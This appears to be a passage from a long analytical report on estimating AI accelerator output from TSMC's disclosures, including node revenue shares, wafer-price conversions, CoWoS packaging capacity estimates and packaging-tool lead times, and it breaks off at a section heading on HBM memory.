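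TSMC's quarterly reports give each node's share of wafer revenue, revenue by type of market, total wafers shipped, inventories and capital spending. On earnings calls, executives give dates for risk and volume production of coming nodes. TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it starts or ships on each node, or which customers and chips those wafers are for. It also doesn't break down each node's revenue by market, so outsiders can't see how much of N3's revenue comes from phones and how much from data centres.

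The node shares are percentages of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging, mask making and other services. TSMC earned about $8.0 billion from N3 wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, which was 28% of its wafer revenue. Wafer revenue was therefore about $28.6 billion, or 85% of total revenue. Press reports often apply the percentages to total sales, which overstates a node's revenue by almost a fifth. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) does this for N2.

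### N2's first year in the accounts

TSMC's newest node, N2, entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company's accounts since then show how a production ramp appears in published financial figures.

| Quarter | N2 share of wafer revenue | N3 share | N5 share | Days of inventory | Gross margin |
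|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | none reported | 28% | 35% | 74 | 62.3% |
| Q1 2026 | none reported | 25% | 36% | 80 | 66.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 3% | 30% | 33% | 87 | 67.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 82 | 66.4% |

Inventory was the first figure to change, rising in the first and second quarters. Unfinished wafers count as inventory, so it rises when a factory fills up with wafers that it can't ship yet. TSMC attributed the first-quarter increase to N2's ramp and strong demand for N3, and the second-quarter increase mainly to N2. Inventory fell in the third quarter because TSMC shipped more wafers.

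N2 revenue first appeared two quarters after the official start of volume production, mostly because of the time wafers spend in the factory. If N2 wafers take the 14 to 20 weeks that Yinug gives for advanced processes, those that TSMC started between October and December 2025 came out between early January and late May 2026. TSMC may also have shipped some in the first quarter without reporting any N2 revenue, because it rounds each node's share of wafer revenue to a whole percentage, and a share below 0.5% (about $150 million at the time) would not appear.

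Rounding also makes the speed of the ramp uncertain. A reported share of 3% could be between 2.5% and 3.5%, and one of 8% between 7.5% and 8.5%. Total revenue rose by 16% between the two quarters, so N2 revenue grew to roughly 2.5 to 4 times its earlier level.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reacted last. New nodes usually lower it because the foundry depreciates expensive new machines while yields are still improving. But TSMC's margin rose in the second quarter, when N2 revenue first appeared, and fell only in the third, by 1.3 percentage points. TSMC attributed the fall mainly to N2, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also reported.

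A fall in margin is therefore late confirmation that a new node is ramping. It is also easy to miss, because other factors can hide it. In July TSMC expected N2 to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, so cost savings and strong demand offset more than half of N2's effect in the third quarter. In the first quarter, the margin had risen by 3.9 points, partly because of the exchange rate. A new node can also lower the margin for years. TSMC expected N3's margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, nearly four years after N3 entered volume production.

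### Converting node revenue into wafers

A forecaster who wants to know how many chips a node can supply needs wafers, not dollars. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the explanation behind its chip components dataset, the conversion is a division:

wafers shipped = node's wafer revenue ÷ average price per wafer

Epoch AI assumes a median price of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000, and $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, with a range of $16,000 to $19,000. At the median price, N3's revenue of $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 corresponds to about 400,000 wafers, or 133,000 a month. The price range alone puts the quarterly total between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers.

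The method gives about 1.28 million N3 wafers and 2.17 million N5-family wafers for 2025. Epoch AI estimates world supply by dividing the total by TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity, which it takes to be 90% (range 85–95%). The result is roughly 3.8 million wafers. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives total shipments of 3.96 million wafers in the fourth quarter, so the two families made up about a quarter of the wafers and 63% of the wafer revenue. This is only a loose check, but the split is plausible because wafers from older nodes are far cheaper.

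SemiAnalysis's estimates of N3 shipments for the same four quarters are all lower, as Epoch AI notes. The last column below shows the average wafer price implied by TSMC's revenue and SemiAnalysis's wafer count.

| Quarter | N3 wafer revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Gap | Price that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
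| Q2 2025 | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 2025 | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 2025 | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI attributes the gap between its wafer estimates and SemiAnalysis's to using one price for the whole year, while the real average moves as customers and variants of N3 change. This would account for the gap varying from quarter to quarter. But SemiAnalysis's count was lower in all four quarters, which suggests that Epoch AI's price of $20,000 per wafer is also somewhat too low. In two quarters, the price needed to close the gap is above the top of Epoch AI's range. An average of about $21,600 would reconcile the two estimates for the year. However, SemiAnalysis may have started from the same published revenue and assumed higher prices, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of the true number of wafers.

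Assuming a fixed wafer price makes estimates of wafer output less reliable over time. If wafer revenue was still 85% of the total in the third quarter of 2026, N3 earned about $13.1 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be 655,000 wafers, 64% more than three quarters earlier. TSMC converted some N5 tools to N3 work and raised the output of its existing factories, but the first of its additional N3 factories isn't due to start volume production until the first half of 2027, and N5 revenue didn't fall over those three quarters. Some of the apparent increase in wafers is therefore probably due to higher prices. At $22,000 a wafer, the estimate drops to 595,000.

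The method counts finished wafers, because TSMC books revenue when it ships them. To estimate when those wafers were started, one subtracts the time they spent in the factory. If that takes 17 weeks, the 400,000 N3 wafers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025 entered production between early June and early September. Outsiders can make this estimate only after TSMC reports its results in January, four to seven months after the wafers were started. By then, many of the chips are already in packaging.

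### Accelerators are a small part of each node's output

Accelerator output is hard to infer from even a perfect wafer count, because most leading-edge wafers go to other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The methodology page instead gives about 7.1% for 2024 and 10% for 2025.

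The methodology's lower figure for 2024, 7.1%, fits Epoch AI's other estimates better. The methodology estimates that the four companies spent $3.1 billion on logic that year, enough to buy about 177,000 wafers at $17,500 each, or 7% of the roughly 2.5 million produced worldwide. All of these numbers come from the same model, so their agreement shows only that the 7.1% figure is consistent with the rest of that model. For 2025, the two pages roughly agree on a share of one tenth. Neither estimate includes the central processors and networking chips in AI servers, or accelerators from other designers.

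If the four designers had doubled their use of logic wafers in 2025, and no other customer had used fewer, leading-edge output would have risen by about 10%. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of N3 shipments differed by more than that in two of the four quarters.

TSMC's N3 revenue can fall while production of AI chips is growing, because phone chips are made on the same node. Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably uses more N3 wafers than all four accelerator designers together. N3 revenue fell by 19% between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while demand for AI chips was growing fast. A year later, in the first quarter of 2026, it fell by about 5%. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11% that quarter, while its revenue from high-performance computing, the market category that includes accelerators, rose by 20%.

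High-performance computing reached 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This share is a better guide to AI demand, but it also includes central processors and networking chips, and it combines every node and chip generation.

heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* points out that TSMC reports Blackwell's process in its 5-nanometre line. That line also includes Hopper, so the switch to Blackwell was practically invisible in the node figures. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, fell from about 680,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to 330,000 in the first quarter of 2025. At about 49 working chips per wafer, as in the earlier calculations, this is a drop of about 7,000 wafers, while TSMC was shipping around 450,000 N5-family wafers a quarter.

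Rubin production is not much easier to identify in revenue by node, because Rubin uses N3, which was already in wide use. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% to 33% between the first and third quarters of 2026, about when Rubin wafers would have been leaving the factory. But Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3, phone chips, central processors and some HBM base dies also use N3.

By a rough calculation, Nvidia could start volume production of Rubin, or delay it by a quarter, without noticeably changing N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue. This assumes that each Rubin package needs two large dies, as Blackwell does, and that a wafer yields about 25 packages at a die yield of 85%. Half a million packages would then need about 20,000 wafers, worth $400 million at $20,000 each. That is 1% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC rounds to the nearest percent. At a die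 yield of 50%, the figure would be 1.7%.

### When a node does limit an accelerator

Node data are much more useful when a chip is among the first on a new node, because the chip can't reach volume before the node does. A forecaster who knew that an accelerator would be among the first N2 products could have ruled out large sales before about April 2026, 27 weeks after the earliest possible start of volume production in October 2025. The N2 shares would also have been some evidence about that chip, although phone makers are large early customers for N2 too.

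A sold-out node also limits accelerators, but it affects the number sold more than the date sales begin, because Nvidia can launch a chip with few wafers but needs many more to supply the whole market. Epoch AI considers logic to have been a softer constraint than packaging or memory in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid other buyers for wafers. AI accounted for a tenth of the wafers, so if all other customers had given up a tenth of theirs, accelerator designers could have had almost twice as many.

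That room has since become smaller, and TSMC expected supply to remain very tight in 2027. When a node is full, the number of accelerators depends on a simple product:

accelerators = node's wafers × accelerators' share of them × working packages per wafer

At 25 two-die packages per wafer, the 400,000 N3 wafers of the fourth quarter of 2025 could supply the logic for 2 million accelerators if accelerators got 20% of the wafers, or 3 million if they got 30%. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's wafer counts for that quarter differ by only 4%, so a forecaster should spend more effort on estimating accelerators' share than on the wafer count. TSMC doesn't publish that share. In April Wei said that TSMC didn't "play favorites" among customers, but that doesn't show how it divides the wafers.

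When a node is at full capacity, the opening dates of new factories indicate when supply can grow substantially. The next N3 factory in Tainan is due to begin volume production in the first half of 2027, so its first accelerators would go on sale between July 2027 and early January 2028. The Arizona factory, the second new Tainan factory and one in Japan follow later in 2027 and in 2028. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from the October call that TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Accelerator output could still grow before the new factories open, because TSMC can convert older tools and phone makers may buy less. TSMC has already seen some weakness in demand for cheaper phones and PCs because of high memory prices.

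### Capital spending

Capital spending indicates capacity earlier than revenue does, but in less detail. TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of its 2026 budget of $60–64 billion on advanced processes ($42–51 billion), about 10% on specialty processes, and 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The advanced spending covers N3, N2 and preparations for the next node, A14, but TSMC doesn't say how much goes to each.

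The delay between spending and output also varies a lot. Wei said in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Money that TSMC spends on a building in 2026 may not affect output until 2029 or later, while tools for a finished building can be in use within a year. The budget combines both kinds of spending, so a 15% increase doesn't imply 15% more wafers in any particular year.

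Quarterly spending is a poor guide to changes in the pace of expansion. TSMC spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The fall in the third quarter doesn't necessarily mean a slowdown, because TSMC kept its budget for the year and would have to spend $19–23 billion in the fourth quarter to meet it. If the January report shows much less than that, late tool deliveries or slow construction could be the reason, and a forecaster should check whether the factory dates have moved.

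For 2027, 张 reports an average analyst estimate of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These estimates support a forecast of strong growth in leading-edge capacity towards the end of the decade, but they don't help predict whether a given accelerator will arrive in one quarter or the next.

### What A14's dates imply

TSMC plans risk production of A14 for 2027 and volume production for 2028. In July it described customers' new tape-outs as ahead of schedule, without naming the customers or the chips. In October it said that it had begun preparing capacity and that more customers were taking part in A14's development than at the same stage of N2.

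The first A14 accelerators would go on sale around July 2028 at the earliest, assuming volume production begins that January and the same 27 weeks pass before sale. If production begins in December 2028, they would go on sale around July 2029. A forecast that has large numbers of A14 accelerators running in early 2028 is therefore almost certainly wrong. Working samples could exist in 2027, though, because risk production starts that year.

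The upper limit is much less certain. If A14 revenue begins in 2028 or 2029, delays like those with N3 (about two years for Google and three for Nvidia) would put Google's first A14 accelerator in 2030 or 2031 and Nvidia's in 2031 or 2032. The delays may well be shorter, because AI companies now have more money and more reason to move early, and because TSMC reports strong interest in A14 from customers for both phones and AI chips. But some designers may prefer to wait for A12, a variant with a new way of delivering power to the chip, which is due in volume production in 2029. An A12 accelerator could not go on sale in volume before about July 2029.

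High-NA scanner orders won't narrow this range. According to 张, TSMC doesn't plan to use those machines until 2030, so A14 should enter volume production without them. A designer's announcement that a particular accelerator will use A14, or a report that the chip has taped out, would be more useful. Until one of these appears, the node schedule is consistent with a first A14 accelerator in any year from 2028 to 2032.

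## Advanced packaging capacity

Unlike leading-edge logic factories, CoWoS packaging lines have been used almost entirely for AI chips, so their capacity indicates the number of accelerators better than any count of logic wafers does. The main difficulty is that TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so forecasters depend on estimates from analysts and the Taiwanese press.

### How CoWoS works

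Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, flat pieces that carry the wiring between chips. It bonds logic dies and HBM stacks onto the interposers, then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects the package to the server. According to SemiAnalysis, the interposer in Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, holds an 814-square-millimetre GPU and six smaller pieces of silicon around it, five or six of which are functioning memory stacks.

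CoWoS capacity is measured in interposer wafers. Each has room for 29 Hopper accelerators, according to *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in *Joule*. A logic wafer with 60 large dies and a yield of 85% gives 51 working dies, enough to fill about 1.8 interposer wafers, so 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month need only about 5,700 logic wafers. Press reports often compare the two kinds of wafer as if a foundry needed equal numbers of each.

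### The bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, compared with a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers. Nvidia alone used 58.5% of CoWoS capacity, or about 377,000 wafers. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the four companies' share higher, at over 90%, largely because it compares 2025's chips with the capacity available about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had fewer lines.

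The four companies' share of the packaging supply reached 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimated their use from chip sales and the supply from press reports about TSMC, so the two figures did not have to match. Their closeness is decent evidence that packaging was limiting output. However, Epoch AI notes that the result for the first quarter of 2025 is fragile, because estimated use exceeds supply in many of its simulations, which is impossible.

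When TSMC's packaging lines are full, chip designers as a group can't ship more accelerators by buying more logic wafers. Nvidia already used more than half of the world's advanced packaging supply in 2024, so it couldn't have doubled its packaging by outbidding other customers, as it could have with logic wafers.

TSMC misjudged how long the shortage would last. In mid-2023 it expected some relief towards the end of 2024, but on its call for the fourth quarter of 2024 it still couldn't meet customers' needs, according to de Vries-Gao's collection of call transcripts. In July 2026 Wei called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). In *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), TrendForce describes a continuous shortage since 2023 and expects slight easing by 2027.

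Epoch AI's estimates seem to conflict with this, because the four companies' share fell to 83–86% in the last three quarters of 2025. Some of the remainder went to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. A second explanation is that the shortage had moved to one variant of CoWoS while another had spare capacity.

### CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. It becomes hard to manufacture as packages grow, and the practical limit is about two logic chips and eight HBM stacks, according to TrendForce research reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*. CoWoS-L instead embeds small silicon bridges in the interposer where chips need dense connections. It allows larger packages but is more complex to make.

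Nvidia used CoWoS-S for Hopper and moved to CoWoS-L for Blackwell. In Epoch AI's model of 2024 and 2025, Google, AMD and Amazon still used CoWoS-S. For about two years, CoWoS-L capacity was therefore in effect Blackwell capacity, which is the closest thing in the supply chain to a public signal for a single chip generation.

The packaging signal worked fairly well for Nvidia's Blackwell products. *Demand for NVIDIA's Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC's CoWoS Total Capacity* (I-Connect007) reported TrendForce's 2024 prediction that they wouldn't reach significant volume until the fourth quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025, partly because CoWoS-L needed lengthy validation. Nvidia had planned to launch them in the second half of 2024. Shipments began at the end of that year, according to the packaging consultancy TechSearch International (2025).

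Total CoWoS capacity would have given a much worse forecast. It more than doubled in 2024, but analysts cited by de Vries-Gao put Nvidia's demand for CoWoS-L at no more than 43,000 wafers, 13% of the total. Outside packaging capacity was also of the wrong type. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* that SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, had a licence for CoWoS-S and the equipment to package Hopper chips. Epoch AI notes that unused CoWoS-S inventory was reportedly building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

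By late 2026, CoWoS-L was no longer specific to one chip generation or even one company. A new CoWoS-L line could package either Nvidia's Blackwell or its Rubin. AMD's accelerators and Meta's MTIA 400 also use CoWoS-L, and TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to follow in 2027. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects 54.6% of the world's high-end accelerators to use CoWoS-L in 2027 and Nvidia to ship 35.1% of all high-end accelerators, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. Even if every Nvidia chip uses CoWoS-L, more than a third of CoWoS-L accelerators would come from other designers.

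### Converting packaging wafers into accelerators

The conversion takes four numbers:

accelerators per month = CoWoS wafers per month × designer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Take Nvidia's Blackwell at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity then at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month, so 70,000 is a reasonable central value. Nvidia's share was 58.5%, which gives about 41,000 wafers. For packaging yield, Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's manufacturing cost uses a range of 65% to 95%, with a midpoint of 80%. Epoch AI keeps its packages-per-wafer values in a separate parameter sheet, so this example uses a Morgan Stanley estimate of 14 Blackwells per wafer, which de Vries-Gao cites. If all of Nvidia's wafers went to Blackwell:

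70,000 × 0.585 × 14 × 0.80 ≈ 459,000 accelerators a month

Across the yield range, the estimate runs from 373,000 to 545,000 Blackwells a month. The figure of 14 per wafer is also uncertain. De Vries-Gao thought it optimistic for a new process and assumed only seven working Blackwells per wafer, which would give 287,000 a month. But Morgan Stanley may have already subtracted failed packages, in which case the calculation above subtracts them twice and the estimate should be 573,000.

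Packages per wafer will also fall as accelerators get bigger. Nvidia's A100, from the generation before Hopper, has an interposer of about 1,600 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has 44 times that area but holds only 28 interposers, because rectangles fit badly on a circle. In 2026 TSMC was mass-producing packages of about 4,700 square millimetres, and its plans for 2028 include one of about 12,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. With the same waste at the edges, a wafer would hold nine of the 2026 packages and three or four of the 2028 ones. TSMC reported a yield above 98% on the 2026 packages, so Epoch AI's yield range for Blackwell is probably too low for mature CoWoS-L today. A forecaster should update packages per wafer and yield together, because the errors partly cancel.

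A more recent DIGITIMES estimate allows a rough check. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that DIGITIMES expects shipments of 26 million accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, and total demand for 2.165 million TSMC CoWoS wafers. These figures imply about 10 accelerators per wafer across all designers. The true number is slightly higher because some of those wafers carry server processors.

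### De Vries-Gao's estimate of AI hardware output

Companies don't publish how much electricity AI uses, so De Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, estimated it from packaging capacity. He used analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 126,500 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and checked the growth against TSMC's statement that capacity had more than doubled. He then multiplied the capacity by analysts' estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's shares and by the number of interposers that fit on a wafer.

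| | CoWoS wafers | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 |

The total is about 1.7 million accelerators in 2023 and 4.0 million in 2024. De Vries-Gao estimated that this hardware could draw 5.3 gigawatts in 2025, after accounting for the rest of each server, cooling and typical utilisation. Nvidia and AMD used 57% of the packaging capacity over the two years. If the hardware made with the other 43%, much of it Google's TPUs, drew as much power per wafer, the total would be 9.4 gigawatts.

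The method depends on analysts' figures, which de Vries-Gao acknowledges may be biased and rest on proprietary models. The results are reasonably consistent with other estimates. Epoch AI, which calculates wafer use from chip sales, estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. De Vries-Gao's estimate of 158,000 is about a sixth lower. Most of the gap with Epoch AI comes from Nvidia's assumed share, which he put at 48% and Epoch AI at 53.4%.

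The split of Nvidia's wafers between chip generations is partly a guess. De Vries-Gao divided the 2023 wafers equally between Ampere and Hopper, and assigned Blackwell the full 43,000 that analysts gave as a maximum. The count is therefore better evidence of Nvidia's total output than of when one generation replaced another.

His most doubtful parameter is seven Blackwells per wafer. Doubling it to 14 would raise the 2024 total by only 7%, but it would nearly double the estimate for Nvidia in 2025 or 2026, when most of the company's packages were CoWoS-L.

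De Vries-Gao also suggested that power demand from new hardware could double in 2025 along with capacity. Capacity did roughly double, to about 645,000 wafers for the year, based on interpolation between Epoch AI's year-end figures. But by his figures, the Hopper chips from one wafer draw about 20 kilowatts (29 × 700 watts), while the Blackwell chips from one wafer draw at most 14 kilowatts (14 × 1,000 watts). Power demand from new accelerators would therefore have grown by clearly less than capacity.

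### Published estimates for 2026 and 2027

TSMC publishes growth rates for its CoWoS capacity but not the capacity itself. It expects capacity to grow by an average of 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). That is a 19-fold increase. Applying 80% a year to the midpoint of Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2023 gives about 152,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027. Most analysts expect far more, but their forecasts could still be consistent with TSMC's growth rate if capacity grew slowly in 2023.

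The estimates below come from different kinds of sources. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed industry estimates that TrendForce had cited. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) translated figures from TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported a target that TSMC had raised. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed its figure to market talk. Two articles from 聯合新聞網, another Taiwanese outlet, carried forecasts from DIGITIMES (*研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*) and the bank UBS (*ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*).

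| Source | Wafers per month, 2026 | Wafers per month, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, June 2025 | 88,000 at year-end | |
| Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 at year-end | |
| TrendForce, via Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 |
| Zeng, March 2026 | 125,000 | |
| TechNews, via AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 at year-end | (260,000 at the end of 2028) |
| Chen, July 2026 | | at least 200,000 |
| DIGITIMES, via 聯合新聞網 | | 220,000 at year-end |
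| UBS, via 聯合新聞網 | 160,000 at year-end, all companies | 180,000 at year-end (270,000 for all companies) |

Later estimates for 2026 are mostly higher, because TSMC kept expanding its plans. TMTPost (2026) reported that in January 2026 TSMC revised its targets for 2026 and 2027, added a second CoWoS plant at one site and converted a line at another from a different kind of packaging. If TechNews is right, DIGITIMES's June 2025 figure was about a third too low.

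Estimates have also been too high. In October 2024 a report republished by TechPowerUp forecast 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, while another report on the same site forecast 65,000. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 is 65,000–75,000.

Chen's figure of 200,000 for 2027 is a minimum, so it doesn't really conflict with the 227,000. The larger figure would be a 114% increase from 106,000, a big change from April 2026, when TrendForce described TSMC's plan as an expansion of over 60% by 2027.

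Epoch AI took its 2026 range partly from DIGITIMES, and most of the other sources probably rely on the same Taiwanese suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For the end of 2026, 125,000–130,000 seems the best central estimate because it is more recent than DIGITIMES's first figure and TSMC raised its plans in between. A range of 105,000 to 140,000 would be prudent.

### Year-end rates, annual output and the effect on chip counts

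Most of these figures are rates at the end of a year, when capacity is highest. If TSMC went from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, its average in 2026 was about 100,000. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 overstates the year's capacity by 30%.

DIGITIMES's two forecasts for 2027 show the same difference between a yearly average and a year-end figure. Its demand forecast comes to an average of 180,000 wafers a month, and its capacity forecast is 220,000 at year-end. If capacity grows steadily from 130,000 to 220,000 over the year, it averages 175,000, so the two forecasts are consistent.

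Installed capacity is also different from output. It is what the lines could process if they were all running and full, but new lines take time to reach full speed and some wait for parts. Epoch AI's 58.5% for Nvidia is a share of installed capacity, while Nvidia's share of the wafers that the four big designers used was about 67%. Multiplying installed capacity by 67% overstates Nvidia's wafers, because it counts some that went to other customers or that nobody used.

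The table applies these corrections one at a time to the 130,000 figure for 2026. It assumes that each wafer yields 11 working accelerators, as in the Blackwell example, and that Nvidia kept its 2025 share.

| Calculation | CoWoS wafers, 2026 | Nvidia accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end rate × 12, Nvidia's share at 67% | 1.56 million | 11.5 million |
| Year-end rate × 12, share at 58.5% | 1.56 million | 10.0 million |
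| Average rate × 12, share at 58.5% | 1.20 million | 7.7 million |
| Same, for chips sold in 2026 (packaged eight weeks earlier) | 1.09 million | 7.0 million |

The least careful calculation gives a result 64% higher than the most careful one, although both start from the same capacity estimate. DIGITIMES forecasts that Nvidia's shipments will grow by 18.2% to 9.1 million in 2027, which implies about 7.7 million in 2026. Calculations that use the averages come much closer to that figure than those that use the year-end rates, but an exact match would be partly luck because the share and the packages per wafer are so uncertain.

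Averaging over the year also reduces the disagreement between sources. The figure of 130,000 for the end of 2026 is 44% higher than 90,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but the averages for the whole year differ by only 25% because both paths start at 70,000.

### Packaging-tool orders

TSMC needs different machines for packaging than for making logic, and they arrive much sooner than EUV scanners. Chen reported in July 2026 that delivery took at least seven to nine months. Tom's Hardware later gave lead times of up to eight months, compared with three to six before. TSMC had reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts on that year's orders to get the machines on time.

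At the beginning of 2026, TSMC told suppliers how much equipment it expected to need for all of 2027, and the amount was much larger than before, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). By July it still hadn't decided which supplier would get which orders, and suppliers worried about late deliveries and a price war. The early forecast covers needs one to two years ahead, but it doesn't commit TSMC to buying the equipment. Several suppliers may also expect to win the same order, so adding up their sales forecasts could count some machines more than once.

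A firm order is better evidence. If TSMC placed one in mid-July 2026, the tools would arrive between mid-February and mid-April 2027. If installation and testing took three months, and chips went on sale eight weeks after packaging began, the first additional accelerators would be available between about July and September 2027. That is 12 to 14 months after the order, at most about half the time for a scanner ordered under early-2025 conditions. The three-month figure is a guess, since TSMC doesn't publish how long it takes to qualify a packaging line.

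By the same arithmetic, TSMC would have to order the last tools between late December 2026 and late February 2027 to have the forecast 220,000 wafers a month of working capacity at the end of 2027. If toolmakers report by spring that they still haven't received large orders, forecasters should lower the year-end figure. Orders can also come well before the deadline. According to an October 2024 report that TechPowerUp republished, TSMC was already placing orders for 2026.

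Tool orders are weak evidence of which accelerator will use the packaging line. They were informative about Blackwell only while Blackwell was the main user of CoWoS-L. Now they are mainly useful for estimating how many accelerators of all kinds TSMC can package about a year after the orders.

### Intel's EMIB and outside packaging companies

Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. This lowers the cost of very large packages but limits how densely the chips can connect. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. Amazon plans to use a simpler version of EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, according to DIGITIMES. TrendForce expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027, while DIGITIMES expects this in the first half of 2028, with TPU v9.

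TecnoAndroid reported that Taiwanese analysts estimated Intel's EMIB-T capacity as equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. Counting only TSMC's capacity, 220,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 260,000 a year later, would miss capacity equal to about 7–9% of TSMC's in 2027 and 15–17% in 2028. The omission in 2027 may be smaller in practice, because DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the world's accelerators that year and Chinese companies 14.1%, which leaves almost nothing for Intel.

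ASE (which owns SPIL) and the American company Amkor also offer packaging similar to CoWoS. DIGITIMES expects demand for it at the two companies to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. Most of the growth comes from two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, so the wafer total is not a measure of accelerator output. According to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), these processors go elsewhere because TSMC's lines are full and it gives accelerators priority. ASE and Amkor therefore add to the supply of accelerators indirectly, by freeing capacity at TSMC.

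Some processors will stay on CoWoS, however. Morgan Stanley expects demand for them to raise AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Some of AMD's wafers would then carry processors, so counting them all as accelerator wafers would overstate AMD's accelerator output. Applying Nvidia's 58.5% share from 2025 to the larger capacity of 2027 would also overstate Nvidia's output.

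The outside companies also explain part of the disagreement over capacity. For the end of 2027, UBS expects 180,000 wafers a month at TSMC, 70,000 at ASE and 20,000 at Amkor. DIGITIMES expects 220,000 at TSMC, 45,000 at ASE and 20,000 at Amkor. The totals, 270,000 and 285,000, differ by only 6%, so the two firms disagree much more about who will do the packaging than about the total. UBS's figures cover the chip-on-wafer step. ASE also mounts finished interposers on substrates for TSMC, and adding that capacity to TSMC's counts the same accelerators twice.

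## Memory qualification, chip testing and server assembly

Blackwell and Rubin can share a packaging line, but Blackwell uses HBM3E memory and Rubin uses its successor, HBM4. The timing of HBM4 is therefore more specific evidence about Rubin than total packaging capacity is. However, AMD's MI455 also uses HBM4, with up to 432 gigabytes per accelerator compared with Rubin's 288, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026).

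### Why memory makers start production before approval

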